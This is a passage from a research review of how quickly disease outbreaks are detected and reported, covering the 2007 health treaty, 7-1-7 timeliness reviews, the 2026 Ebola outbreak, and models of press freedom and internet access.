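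Even a 46% cut can't simply be credited to the treaty, because delays were already getting shorter, and that trend leaves little improvement for the treaty to explain. If outbreaks were spread evenly over the 19 calendar years from 1996 to 2014, those before June 2007 began in late 2001 on average and those afterwards in early 2011, about 9.5 years later. Over that gap, a steady yearly ratio of 1.055 would alone give a before-and-after ratio of 1.055^9.5, or about 1.66, which is not far below 1.84 and well within its interval. For public communication, the steady trend predicts a ratio of about 1.26, higher than the 1.18 that Kluberg and colleagues found.

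Kluberg and colleagues also tried dividing lines in June of other years. The ratio for discovery was highest with the line in 2005, at 2.01 (1.60–2.53), two years before the treaty took effect. If outbreaks were spread evenly over time, a steady trend would give about the same ratio for every dividing line, so the peak suggests that much of the improvement came in the middle of the decade. The exact year is uncertain because the intervals for 2005 and 2007 overlap almost entirely.

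If the treaty had shortened delays, one would expect reporting to speed up before discovery, because the duty to notify WHO within 24 hours applied from June 2007, while the target date for building surveillance capacity was June 2012. The data show a clear improvement only in discovery. States may have begun to prepare as soon as they adopted the treaty in May 2005, which would fit the peak but would not fit this pattern as well.

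However, public communication is an imperfect test of the treaty, because a state can notify WHO promptly without telling the public. A better test would use the dates on which states notified WHO and estimate both the existing trend and any sudden change in 2007 in the same model.

Case studies offer some support for the treaty's general approach. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* examines the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which health workers in Mexico and the United States noticed at the end of a normal flu season. No single finding in either country was exceptional, so recognising the pandemic could have taken longer if countries had not shared information. The article concludes that the time saved cannot be quantified. It also suggests that global alerts could have come about a week earlier if laboratories had tested samples from California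 more urgently.

### Other possible causes

SARS is an obvious alternative dividing point, because it alarmed governments four years before the treaty took effect. In *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, Mondor and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after WHO's first global SARS alert in March 2003. After adjusting for region and the type of source that first reported the outbreak, they found that the average communication delay after the alert was 71% of what it had been before.

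This comparison has the same weakness as the one for 2007. Mondor and colleagues also estimated that delays shrank by about 6% a year for outbreaks that governments reported first and by about 4% for the others. Over the seven years between the midpoints of the two periods, these trends would reduce delays to between 65% and 75% of their earlier length. The 71% is therefore about what steady shortening would produce if SARS had made no difference.

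There is more direct evidence that governments invested in surveillance after SARS. *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia* reports that China's influenza network grew from 63 laboratories and 197 hospitals in 2005 to 441 laboratories and 556 hospitals in 2009. This may help explain the improvement in the Western Pacific. But SARS, the new treaty or bird flu could have prompted the expansion, and it came after 2005, when the before-and-after ratio peaked.

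The internet may have shortened measured delays in two ways. It helps news travel, and McAlarnen and colleagues found shorter lags in countries with more internet use. It also changes which reports researchers can find. A local newspaper's report from 1996 may never have reached ProMED, while a similar report from 2010 was probably online, where automated systems could collect it. The measured communication delay would then fall even if local people heard the news no sooner.

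The overall median delay could fall without any country improving if the mix of regions changed. Suppose that three quarters of one year's outbreaks are in Africa and the rest are in the Western Pacific. Suppose also that each region has a constant hazard and its usual median communication delay, which is 43 days in Africa and 19 in the Western Pacific. The overall median is then about 35 days. If the shares are reversed the next year, it falls to 23 days. A similar shift occurred in the data in 2007, when the Western Pacific had more outbreaks than Africa, and this may have affected the comparison of delays before and after that year.

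The mix of regions can't be the main reason discovery looks faster, because the yearly ratios within regions range from 1.04 to 1.08, close to the global 1.055. The mix of diseases is harder to rule out, because Kluberg and colleagues had too few outbreaks to analyse diseases separately. Bird flu often puts people in hospital, and under their dating rules a hospital visit can count as discovery, so more bird flu in the sample could make discovery look faster.

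SARS, the treaty and the spread of the internet all affected many countries within a few years of one another. With only 347 outbreaks, global trends alone are probably not enough to separate their effects.

### The gap between official and informal reports

Official sources seem to have nearly caught up with informal ones, such as the press and ProMED. Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting*, found a median gap of only 1.26 days in 2012. They compare this with gaps of 16, 10 and 4 days in earlier research and describe a continuous narrowing. But the four figures measure different things:

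| Source | Outbreaks | What the gap compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Outbreaks in WHO's bulletin | First informal report and WHO's bulletin | 16 days |
| Mondor and colleagues | 266 outbreaks, 1996–2009 | Outbreaks first reported by informal sources and outbreaks first reported by governments | 10 days |
| Tsai and colleagues | Bird flu and H1N1, 2003–2009 | ProMED and WHO's bulletin | 4 days (mean) |
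| Bahk and colleagues | 111 outbreaks, June to December 2012 | First informal report and first report from any official website or social media account | 1.26 days (median) |

WHO's bulletin is a slow official source, whereas Bahk and colleagues also counted faster ones, such as ministries' Facebook pages. That would have narrowed the gap even if officials had become no faster. The 10-day gap is the difference between a median of 33 days for 163 outbreaks that governments reported first and 23 days for 103 that others reported first, so it doesn't compare reports of the same outbreak. The difference was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared once Mondor and colleagues adjusted for region and period.

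How Bahk and colleagues chose their outbreaks also matters. They began with 170 official reports and kept the 111 for which they could find an informal report. Informal sources came first in 70% of these, or about 78 outbreaks, which is only 46% of the original 170. The study also left out outbreaks that only informal sources reported, and nobody knows how many there were.

Some informal reports may repeat official information. On 24 July 2012, the BBC reported seven cases of Legionnaires' disease in Stoke-on-Trent, England, at 11:47. The UK's Health Protection Agency published the same number at 12:18. The BBC quite possibly got its information from the agency, in which case the 31-minute gap reflects only how quickly journalists publish.

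There is better evidence that governments themselves became faster. Mondor and colleagues found that for outbreaks governments reported first, the average delay each year was 0.94 times the previous year's (interval 0.91–0.97), a statistically significant improvement. For other outbreaks, the ratio was 0.96 (0.91–1.01), which was not statistically significant. The two trends are too similar to show that governments improved more than informal sources did.

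A small gap between two sources' reports doesn't mean that an outbreak became public early, since both may first report it on day 50 of the outbreak. Larger gaps also still occur. ProMED posted about the pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan, later named Covid-19, on 30 December 2019. WHO's bulletin followed six days later, on 5 January 2020 (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2025, *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*).

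### What is known about the years since 2014

It is not known whether outbreaks worldwide become public faster today than in 2014. Newer measurements exist for Africa and for single outbreaks, but they use different definitions of delay, so they can't be added directly to the global series.

Extending the series from WHO's Disease Outbreak News would be difficult because the bulletin's contents have changed. *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, a paper by Carlson and colleagues, shows that a smaller number of diseases made up a growing share of the reports between 1996 and 2019. Some large outbreaks are missing, including the 2015 H1N1 epidemic in India, which had more than 30,000 cases. From 2015 to 2019, the bulletin's only influenza A reports from outside China were one from Canada and one from the Netherlands.

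WHO's reporting continued to change during the Covid-19 pandemic. It published an average of 116 reports a year up to 2019, but only about 60 a year from 2020 to 2023, or 242 in total. Of these 242 reports, Weets and colleagues found that only nine were about Covid-19 and eight were specific to China, which had previously been the subject of more reports than any other country. WHO moved its regular updates on Covid-19 and mpox to separate situation reports.

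Such changes can create or hide a trend. For instance, if health workers usually notice routine cholera outbreaks quickly and WHO stopped covering them, the median delay would rise even if no country became slower.

WHO's publishing rules cause a further problem. According to a 2024 article by WHO staff, summarised by Weets and colleagues, WHO publishes a report after a state's notification if information about the outbreak is already public or if authoritative information is needed. An outbreak that a state reports confidentially and that never leaks may therefore stay out of the bulletin, so those that appear will tend to be ones that became public anyway.

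The bulletin's dates also need checking. One report on bird flu in Vietnam, published on 11 January 2009, says the patient fell ill on 28 January. About six months of reports from 2019 disappeared when WHO moved its website, although Carlson and colleagues had already saved them. Their database has fields for the dates of onset, detection and notification, but the day is often blank.

To extend the series, a researcher could start from a fuller list of outbreaks, such as WHO's internal records, and compare only outbreaks of the same disease in the same region. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to this, using WHO's regional database to study 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. It defines detection as the day national authorities learned of the outbreak, and measures the notification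 delay from that day until the country informed WHO.

| Year | Median days from onset to detection | Median days from detection to notification of WHO | Outbreaks with usable detection dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 | 73% |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 61% |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 | 54% |

Between 2017 and 2019, authorities became faster at detecting outbreaks but slower at notifying WHO. Both changes remained after Impouma and colleagues adjusted for the type of disease and features of the country, with hazard ratios of 2.59 for detection and 0.40 for notification.

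The improvement in detection is probably real, but the median fell from 14 to 4 days, or 71%, in two years, compared with about 9% at the rate Kluberg and colleagues found for Africa. Missing dates may account for some of the difference, because by 2019 almost half of the outbreaks had no usable detection date. If those were the slow ones, the median is too low. Detection time also varied widely by type of disease, with a median of 2 days for diseases spread by food or water and 28 days for diseases that vaccines can prevent.

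The most recent regional figures look even better, but they use different definitions. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, studied 83 African outbreaks from 2024 and found medians of 4 days to detection and less than one day from then to notification. They counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient arrived at a health facility, whether or not anyone there recognised an outbreak, and as notified when national authorities, rather than WHO, knew of it. The median time to detection was 4 days in both 2019 and 2024, but because the definitions differ, the match is a coincidence. Health ministries supplied the dates in questionnaires, without systematic outside checks. Even by these measures, only 40% of the outbreaks met the target of detection in under 3 days.

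Missing dates are a common problem in this research. In *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, which covers Uganda from 2018 to 2022, only 82 of 129 eligible outbreaks had complete documentation. *Exploring the burden of cholera in the WHO African region* covers 2000 to 2023 and gives median detection times ranging from the same day in Kenya and five other countries to 29 days in Angola. Each country's median covers the whole period, so these figures don't show whether any country became faster.

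Dangerous outbreaks can still go unnoticed for weeks. In 2022, Uganda confirmed an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus, on 20 September. Investigators later traced the first symptoms to 8 August, 43 days earlier. *The geography of waiting* attributes much of this delay to gaps in surveillance: 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics, which were poorly linked to the national reporting system. One outbreak can't show whether detection in Uganda was getting slower or faster, but it shows that a short regional median delay doesn't guarantee that health workers will notice the next Ebola outbreak quickly.

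## How to find which stage is slow and whether weak surveillance explains it

A health ministry can find which stage of an outbreak response was slow by recording when each stage happened and asking the people involved what delayed them. Several ministries now do this with the 7-1-7 target. In their reviews, officials often blame late detection on health workers who did not suspect an unusual disease and on slow laboratory tests, both signs of weak surveillance. It is harder to show that surveillance capacity explains why some countries are faster than others, because the available measures of capacity also reflect wealth, region and politics.

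### How a 7-1-7 review works

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, tested the target with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Each review went through the same steps:

1. Officials choose an event, gather the existing reports on it and ask local and national responders to fill the gaps.
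2. They date its emergence, detection and notification, and each early response action. Detection is the day any source or system first recorded the event. Notification is the day someone first reported it to a public health authority responsible for acting.
3. They calculate the intervals and compare them with the targets of 7, 1 and 7 days.
4. For each stage, they write down the bottlenecks, meaning conditions that delayed action, and the enablers, meaning conditions that sped it up.
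5. At a one-day workshop, they check the findings and agree on which bottlenecks to fix first.

The last 7 days are for seven actions, and the response counts as complete only when all those that apply to the event are done:

- start an investigation or send a team
- analyse how severe the outbreak is and who is at risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- begin treatment and infection control in health facilities
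- begin countermeasures in the community
- inform and involve the public
- set up a way to coordinate the response

Officials describe bottlenecks in their own words. Bochner and colleagues sorted the 129 descriptions they received into 26 categories and noted whether each problem arose in a clinic or community, at district or state level, or nationally. This lets researchers count bottlenecks across many outbreaks.

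The bottleneck identified should be something a ministry can fix. When yellow fever outbreaks became more frequent in Nigeria in 2017, only four laboratories in the country could test for the disease, and many samples had to go to Côte d'Ivoire. According to the public health website Prevent Epidemics, Nigeria's disease control agency found the problem by looking at its delays and added three laboratories to the network.

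The detection date can be misleading if it is taken from the first record of an event, which can come long before anyone recognises an outbreak. The wait for recognition then counts as notification delay, which may explain some extreme results. Moussana and colleagues, who count detection from the first patient's arrival at a health facility, list a 2024 meningitis outbreak with a notification delay of 103 days. It is more likely that nobody recognised the outbreak for most of that time than that somebody knew and did not report it.

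*Finding Outbreaks Faster*, by Smolinski, Crawley and Olsen, reports that researchers in pilot studies in Southeast Asia often could not find the date an outbreak was detected, although the date it was reported was usually available. Without a detection date, a researcher can measure the total delay but can't tell which stage caused it.

The reviews also provide little information about reluctance to report. The target has no deadline for the first public report, and the officials who name the bottlenecks often handled the outbreak themselves. They are unlikely to admit that they held back the news, even if they would readily write that a laboratory was slow.

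### What the reviews have found

Bochner and colleagues reviewed 41 events from 2018 to 2022. The median times were 6 days to detection, less than a day from detection to notification, and 8 days from notification to a complete response. Only 11 events met the targets for all three stages. Officials picked events that represented their country's risks and had data available, so the sample probably leaves out the most poorly documented outbreaks.

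The commonest bottleneck differed by stage:

| Stage | Commonest bottleneck | Share of that stage's bottlenecks | Where most bottlenecks arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Health workers unaware of the disease or not suspecting it | 12 of 41 (29%) | Clinics and communities (61%) |
| Notification | Failure to report | 7 of 32 (22%) | District or state level (44%) |
| Response | Lack of money or other resources to start | 9 of 56 (16%) | District or state level (39%) |

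Detection times depended heavily on the disease. The median was 1 day for diseases spread through food or water, 6 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, 16 days for vaccine-preventable diseases and 38 days for diseases spread by insects and ticks. A country's detection times can therefore change from one year to the next because it had different diseases.

Thailand, which piloted the target in 2024 and extended it nationwide in 2025, has by far the largest set of results. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers all 1,435 events that met the national criteria for a health threat between January 2024 and June 2025. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* covers 58 events in Cambodia. The table also includes the 83 African outbreaks of 2024 that Moussana and colleagues studied, although they used different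 thresholds.

| Events | Number | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| WHO African Region, 2024 | 83 | 40% (under 3 days) | 73% | 59% (started within 2 days) | not given |

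Thailand's median time to detection was 0 days, which seems implausibly fast. This is probably because the clock for endemic diseases starts only when cases cross a threshold, and a system that counts cases regularly can notice that on the same day. Among diseases that Thailand classes as dangerous, officials detected only 71% of events on time, but notified 95% and responded to 99% on time. Detection was the weakest stage for those diseases, although notification was the weakest overall.

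One of the Cambodian figures seems to be wrong. The paper reports that detection met the 7-day target in 8 of 23 events in 2025, or 35%, but it also gives a median of 5 days for that year, which means at least half of the events met the target. The yearly counts of events that met the target also add up to 29, while the stated total is 36. Both problems disappear if 8 is the number of events that missed the target, so that 15 of 23, or 65%, met it. In that case, detection improved slightly from 63% in 2024 rather than falling to 35%.

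Counting bottlenecks is a risky way to find the slow stage, as Liberia's reviews show. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection* lists 542 bottlenecks in 134 events from January 2024 to June 2025. Of these, 319 affected the response, 174 detection and 49 notification. But the response consists of seven actions, so more can go wrong, and a bottleneck that caused an hour's delay counts as much as one that caused a month's. Health workers' low awareness or low suspicion accounted for 24 of the detection bottlenecks, and poor training for another 12.

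The older study of the African Region by Impouma and colleagues did not use the target or record bottlenecks. In 2017 to 2019, the median time from onset until national authorities learned of an outbreak was 8 days, and the median time from then until they notified WHO was 3 days. At most half of the outbreaks could therefore have met a 7-day detection target. The 3 days cannot be compared with the notification times in the table, because a report to WHO comes later than a report to a district or national office.

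Moussana and colleagues also divide the laboratory stage into steps. Health workers took samples within two days of detection in 95% of outbreaks, and 77% of the samples reached a laboratory within another two days. But laboratories reported results within a day of receiving the sample in only 48% of outbreaks. For polio, the median time from taking a sample to a confirmed result was 47 days. So faster testing would save more time than faster transport.

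### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026

The 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola virus, shows how much the slow stage can depend on the choice of dates. By mid-November it had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Six months on, accessing hard-to-reach communities key to halting Ebola outbreak* (2026). *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* gives these dates for its first weeks:

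| Date | Event | Days after 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | A health worker in Rwampara falls ill, the earliest case known at the time | 0 |
| 5 May | A social media alert describes unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu | 11 |
| 8 May | The province receives an official alert | 14 |
| 12–13 May | Field teams investigate | 18–19 |
| 14 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa finds an ebolavirus other than Zaire in 8 of 13 samples | 20 |
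| 15 May | The laboratory confirms Bundibugyo virus and the ministry declares an outbreak | 21 |

On these dates, detection took 11 days, missing the 7-day target. Notification took 3 days, from 5 to 8 May, against a target of 1. Laboratory detection of the virus came 6 days after notification, within the 7 days allowed. The response as a whole probably missed its target, because Ituri, the affected province, still lacked standard Ebola treatment centres when field teams made their first assessments.

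However, *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* and *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* both report that WHO learned of the deaths on 5 May. If that counts as notification, there was no delay and notification met its target, but the laboratory result came 9 days later, too late for the response target. A three-day change in the notification date therefore changes which stage was slow, from notification to response.

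Much of the laboratory delay came from the available test. The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, could test only for the Zaire type, and the result was negative. The samples then went to Kinshasa for a test that covers the whole virus family. The ministry declared the outbreak within a day of the first positive result, so reluctance to announce it can't explain much of the delay after that point. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

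So many cases are hard to reconcile with a start on 24 April. In August, WHO's regional director said that genetic sequencing put the start in February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). If so, detection on 5 May would have taken 66 to 93 days rather than 11. The exact start was still being debated in September (allAfrica, 2026, *Congo-Brazzaville*).

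If the outbreak began in February, detection is the slowest stage, and the main bottleneck is that health workers did not suspect Ebola. A review done in May would have given much more weight to the laboratory. Ministries should therefore repeat a review if investigators later find earlier cases.

### Do countries with more capacity report faster?

Kluberg and colleagues had no direct measure of surveillance capacity, so they instead used the Human Development Index, a United Nations score that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. They divided countries into four groups by how much each country's rank on the index changed between 1990 and 2013.

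| Change in rank | Median days to discovery (95% interval) | Median days to public communication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Most improvement | 5 (4–14.5) | 20 (13–33) |
| High-intermediate | 11.5 (6.8–19) | 21.5 (15–28) |
| Low-intermediate | 21 (14–33) | 23 (15–40.5) |
| Most decline | 26 (17–32) | 48 (32–58) |

Discovery was slower in each successive group, as one would expect if development improves surveillance. Public communication took 20 to 23 days in the first three groups, although their median time to discovery ranged from 5 to 21 days. Countries that discovered outbreaks earlier generally did not tell the public much earlier, so surveillance capacity seems to explain delays in discovery better than delays in communication.

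In the group with the most decline, discovery became significantly faster over time (yearly hazard ratio 1.05), but public communication became no faster (1.00). In the two middle groups, both became significantly faster.

A change in rank is a poor measure of capacity. The group with the "most improvement" runs from a fall of 2 places to a rise of 22, so it includes any country whose rank stayed the same, whether its surveillance is excellent or poor. Countries in the other three groups all fell, by 3 to 58 places. The measure is also missing for 21% of outbreaks.

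Region may explain much of the pattern. The group with the most improvement had medians of 5 and 20 days, almost the same as the Western Pacific's 5 and 19. The group with the most decline had medians of 26 and 48 days, close to Africa's 27 and 43. The comparison may therefore be largely between Asian bird flu and African cholera and yellow fever. Kluberg and colleagues analysed region and development separately, so we can't tell from their results whether development matters within a region.

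Impouma and colleagues provide a partial test, because all their outbreaks were in Africa. The median time to detection was 9 days in low-income countries and 8 days in the others. After adjusting for disease type and other features of the country, they found a hazard ratio of 1.01 (0.68–1.52) between the two groups. Countries that spent a larger share of their income on health were not clearly faster at detecting outbreaks either (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.75–1.65). The intervals are too wide to rule out a useful effect. Neither variable measures surveillance itself, so a poor country with a good reporting network would count as low-capacity.

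The Epidemic Preparedness Index comes closer to measuring capacity. Oppenheim and colleagues published it in 2019, in *Assessing global preparedness for the next pandemic*. It scores countries from 0 to 100 on economic resources, public health communications, infrastructure, public health systems and institutional capacity. The index covers many more countries than the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts help assess a country's readiness for health emergencies, and the two sets of scores correlate strongly, at about 0.85.

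Oppenheim and colleagues checked the index against how quickly countries reported human influenza cases. Better-prepared countries reported outbreaks faster, according to *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* (Meadows, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2022). This comparison is better evidence for the role of capacity than a change in development rank, and because it covers only one disease, it isn't affected by countries having different mixes of diseases.

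But the index covers far more than surveillance. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and have effective institutions, and they may also have a freer press or less to fear from announcing an outbreak. The correlation therefore can't show that more laboratories or better-trained staff would speed up reporting. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the public health part of the index with reporting speed among countries with similar incomes and politics.

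### Underreporting and delay

Meadows and colleagues used the index to study underreporting, the share of cases that never reach the official count. This is different from delay, because a country could report its first case within two days and still miss 90% of all cases, or eventually count every case but publish nothing for two months.

They searched the literature for estimates of the share of true cases that countries had reported. They used 112 of the 255 estimates, leaving out those for *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, two common causes of food poisoning, because these made up over half of the data and came only from rich countries. They then tested which features of the disease and the country predicted the share reported.

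Whether a case was reported depended more on the disease than on the country. The odds of reporting rose by about 7% for each additional percentage point in the disease's death rate, and were 12 times as high for sexually transmitted infections, for which many countries have special tracking programmes. The odds were 48% higher when a country's preparedness score was 10 points higher, and 57% higher for each step towards less pro-government media bias on a five-point scale.

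Meadows and colleagues say preparedness makes a case 48% "more likely" to be reported, but the 48% is an increase in the odds, not the probability. If a country reports 20% of cases, its odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Raising them by 48% gives 0.37, which is a probability of 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. If the country already reports 80% of cases, the same effect raises the share only to about 86%.

Underreporting can also cause delay. Suppose that health workers report each case with the same probability *q*. On average, the first report then comes after 1/*q* cases. If the total number of cases doubles every *d* days, reaching that number takes roughly

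*d* × log₂(1/*q*) days.

If cases double every 5 days, the first report comes after about 12 days when *q* is 20% and about 9 days when it is 27%. Through its effect on *q*, a 10-point increase in preparedness would make the first report only about 2 days earlier. Preparedness has a much larger effect on the number of cases officials count, so a result about underreporting is weak evidence about reporting speed.

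Of the estimates Meadows and colleagues collected, 56% came from countries with preparedness scores of 80 or more, so there is less evidence on the countries where surveillance is weakest. The scores also start only in 2016, while some of the estimates date from the 1970s. A country that built up its surveillance in between would be scored on capacity it did not have when its cases went unreported.

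### Outbreaks that only some countries find

Countries with good surveillance can look slow because they find outbreaks that others never list. Missed outbreaks distort a median in the same way as concealed ones. A country that misses every hard-to-notice outbreak can have a shorter median delay than its neighbour, even if the neighbour found each outbreak that both list sooner.

The effect is probably present in the African data. Impouma and colleagues' sample for 2017 to 2019 includes 21 outbreaks in Uganda, more than in any other country, and none in São Tomé and Príncipe, Guinea-Bissau, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea or Eswatini. Some of these six countries are very small and may have had few outbreaks, but it is unlikely that all six had none in three years. Some of the outbreaks they missed would presumably have had long delays, so the comparison understates how much weak surveillance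 slows detection.

National 7-1-7 results have the same weakness. Thailand assessed about 80 events a month and Cambodia about 2, although Thailand has only about four times as many people. Thailand's list probably includes many small events that would not appear on Cambodia's. Including them could make Thailand look faster, if small events are easy to date and report, or slower, if they are hard to notice. So the gap between 85% and 62% for timely detection does not measure the difference in the countries' capacity.

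One way to reduce the problem is to compare only outbreaks that would be hard for any country to miss, such as those with many deaths. Another is to report the number of outbreaks per million people alongside the median delay. If a country's delays are short but it reports far fewer outbreaks than similar neighbours, it may be missing the ones it would have been slow to report.

### The funding cuts since 2025

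Nobody seems to have measured how recent cuts in surveillance funding have affected delays. In early 2025, the United States ended about 83% of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had paid for surveillance networks, laboratories and sample transport in many countries. The 2026 Ebola outbreak looked like an obvious consequence of these cuts, because USAID had supported community surveillance and laboratory logistics in eastern Congo.

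Mirugwe (2026) argues in *The cost of blind spots* that losing these programmes may have contributed to the slow start, but calls this account circumstantial. He knows of no published data on which activities in eastern Congo stopped, and no comparison of detection there before and after the cuts. Armed conflict, the area's remoteness, or a test that detected only the Zaire type could also explain the delay.

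Mirugwe also compares the delay with those in the African Region study. It is well outside the historical range, as Mirugwe claims, only if it is counted from February. The province received its official alert 14 days after 24 April, and the laboratory found the virus 20 days after that date. Both delays are within the middle half of those in the study, which runs from 2 to 28 days. Even the delay from February is similar to the 85 days that passed before Guinea notified WHO of Ebola in 2014, when USAID was still operating.

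A better test would compare districts that lost American funding with similar districts that did not, using outbreaks of the same diseases before and after early 2025. It would also have to count the outbreaks each district found, because a district that loses its surveillance staff may stop finding the ones with long delays. Its median delay could then fall even as its surveillance got worse.

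## How to test whether press freedom and internet access speed reporting

Outbreaks probably become public sooner in countries with a free press, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. It is harder to tell whether internet access helps, because internet use was growing almost everywhere while reporting was getting faster for other reasons. The two main studies describe different intervals, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. McAlarnen and colleagues found shorter reporting lags where the press was freer, while Tsai and colleagues found that WHO's reports lagged further behind ProMED's in freer countries.

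### Comparing 32 models

McAlarnen and colleagues started with the 398 outbreaks that Chan and colleagues had collected for 1996 to 2009. They dropped 52 without an identified pathogen, 27 for which they lacked data on the country in that year, and one on Réunion, an overseas part of France that national statistics describe poorly. For the other 318, they tried to predict the lag from five variables:

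- the press freedom score of Freedom House, an American organisation, which runs from 0 (freest) to 100
- internet users per 100 people
- mobile phone subscriptions per 100 people
- health spending per person
- whether the pathogen infects only humans or also lives in animals

A model can include or leave out each of the five variables, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible models. All of them use the geometric distribution, and the variables they include raise or lower the daily chance that an outbreak becomes public.

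A model with more variables always fits the same data at least as well, even if the extra ones are irrelevant. McAlarnen and colleagues therefore ranked the models by Akaike's Information Criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra parameter:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, and *L* is the probability the fitted model assigns to the observed lags. A lower AIC is better. The model with press freedom alone has two parameters, a constant and a coefficient, and its ln *L* is −1,087.30. Its AIC is therefore 4 + 2,174.60 = 2,178.60, which is 15.7 higher than the best model's.

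| Variables in the model | *k* | ln *L* | AIC | Difference from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1,093.43 | 2,188.87 | 26.0 |
| Press freedom | 2 | −1,087.30 | 2,178.60 | 15.7 |
| Internet use | 2 | −1,085.52 | 2,175.05 | 12.1 |
| Press freedom and internet use | 3 | −1,082.08 | 2,170.16 | 7.3 |
| Press freedom, internet use, health spending and phones | 5 | −1,076.45 | 2,162.90 | 0 |
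| All five | 6 | −1,076.26 | 2,164.52 | 1.6 |

Only the differences between models' scores matter. If two scores differ by *Δ*, the better model has e^(*Δ*/2) times as much support from the data, after the penalty. For press freedom and internet use together, the factor is about 38. McAlarnen and colleagues count differences of 2 to 8 as weak evidence and larger ones as strong. By that rule, there is only weak evidence that health spending and phones add anything to the two main variables.

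To judge a single variable, it is more useful to look at the best model that leaves it out. The best of the 16 models without press freedom is 10.6 worse than the overall best, and the best of the 16 without internet use is 15.7 worse. Each of the two therefore helps to predict the lag in a way that the other variables can't replace. (One of the 32 fits must contain an error, because adding health spending to internet use and phones lowers ln *L*, which is impossible. Correcting it would not change these results.)

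AIC only ranks models, so the best one can still predict poorly. Here, the best model raises ln *L* by 17 over the model with no variables, or about 0.05 per outbreak, which makes the observed lag of a typical outbreak only about 5% more probable. Knowing how free a country's press is and how many people are online therefore barely helps predict how long a particular outbreak there will take to become public.

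### Does the result hold up?

None of the 32 models includes the year. Internet use rose in almost every country between 1996 and 2009, and public communication about outbreaks also became faster, with a yearly hazard ratio of 1.062. If internet access had no effect and delays shortened only because laboratories improved, outbreaks in places with many internet users would still tend to be more recent and reported faster, so internet access would appear to speed reporting. This is less of a problem for press freedom, which did not rise steadily around the world.

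The fall in China's expected lag between 2003 and 2009 doesn't show whether press freedom and internet access speed reporting, because both figures are predictions from China's press freedom, internet use and other inputs, rather than averages of lags in Chinese outbreaks. McAlarnen and colleagues suggest that scrutiny after SARS and the new International Health Regulations may explain the fall, but the model includes neither. China's press remained "not free" throughout, and in the best model more phones and health spending lengthen the predicted lag, so the fall must come mostly from growing internet use.

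At least 37 of the lags must start from a date other than onset, and others probably do too. The model without variables has a single parameter, so the mean lag can be calculated from its ln *L*. It is about 11 days, which gives a total of roughly 3,500 days for all 318 outbreaks. If the exclusions removed the same share of the 281 outbreaks with known start dates as of the whole collection, about 112 outbreaks with lags of at least 32 days, the median from onset, would remain. Those lags alone would total almost 3,600 days, more than the total for all 318 outbreaks, unless the exclusions happened to remove many of the slowest outbreaks.

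The study is more useful for judging whether press freedom speeds reporting if it measured delays from a point closer to an outbreak's discovery, because journalists can usually publish only what somebody has already noticed.

The short mean casts doubt on the paper's most striking claim, that the expected lag falls from more than a month in countries without internet users to one day in countries where 75 in 100 people are online. About half of the outbreaks were in Africa, where few people used the internet at the time. An expected lag of 30 days for those outbreaks would make the overall mean about 15 days, even if all the others became public immediately. The predicted lag is only 12 days for the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2007, when few people there used the internet.

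Another warning sign is that lags were longer with more phones and health spending, which McAlarnen and colleagues call unintuitive. They point to countries such as China and Vietnam, which had many phones and many outbreaks, and to outbreaks in rich countries, such as Legionnaires' disease in Norway. Another explanation is that internet use, phones and health spending all rise with income. When variables overlap this much, a model can overestimate the effect of one and compensate by getting the direction of another wrong. The estimated benefit of internet use could therefore be too large.

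The 318 outbreaks are also not independent. Two outbreaks in the same country and year share a press freedom score, and a well-run health ministry would speed up the reporting of both. The AIC comparison treats all the outbreaks as independent, so it overstates the evidence for one model over another.

The data don't include concealed outbreaks, which creates a bias in the other direction. Concealment is probably more common where the press is not free, so the true effect of press freedom could be larger than the models' estimates.

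### Why the gap can widen when news comes earlier

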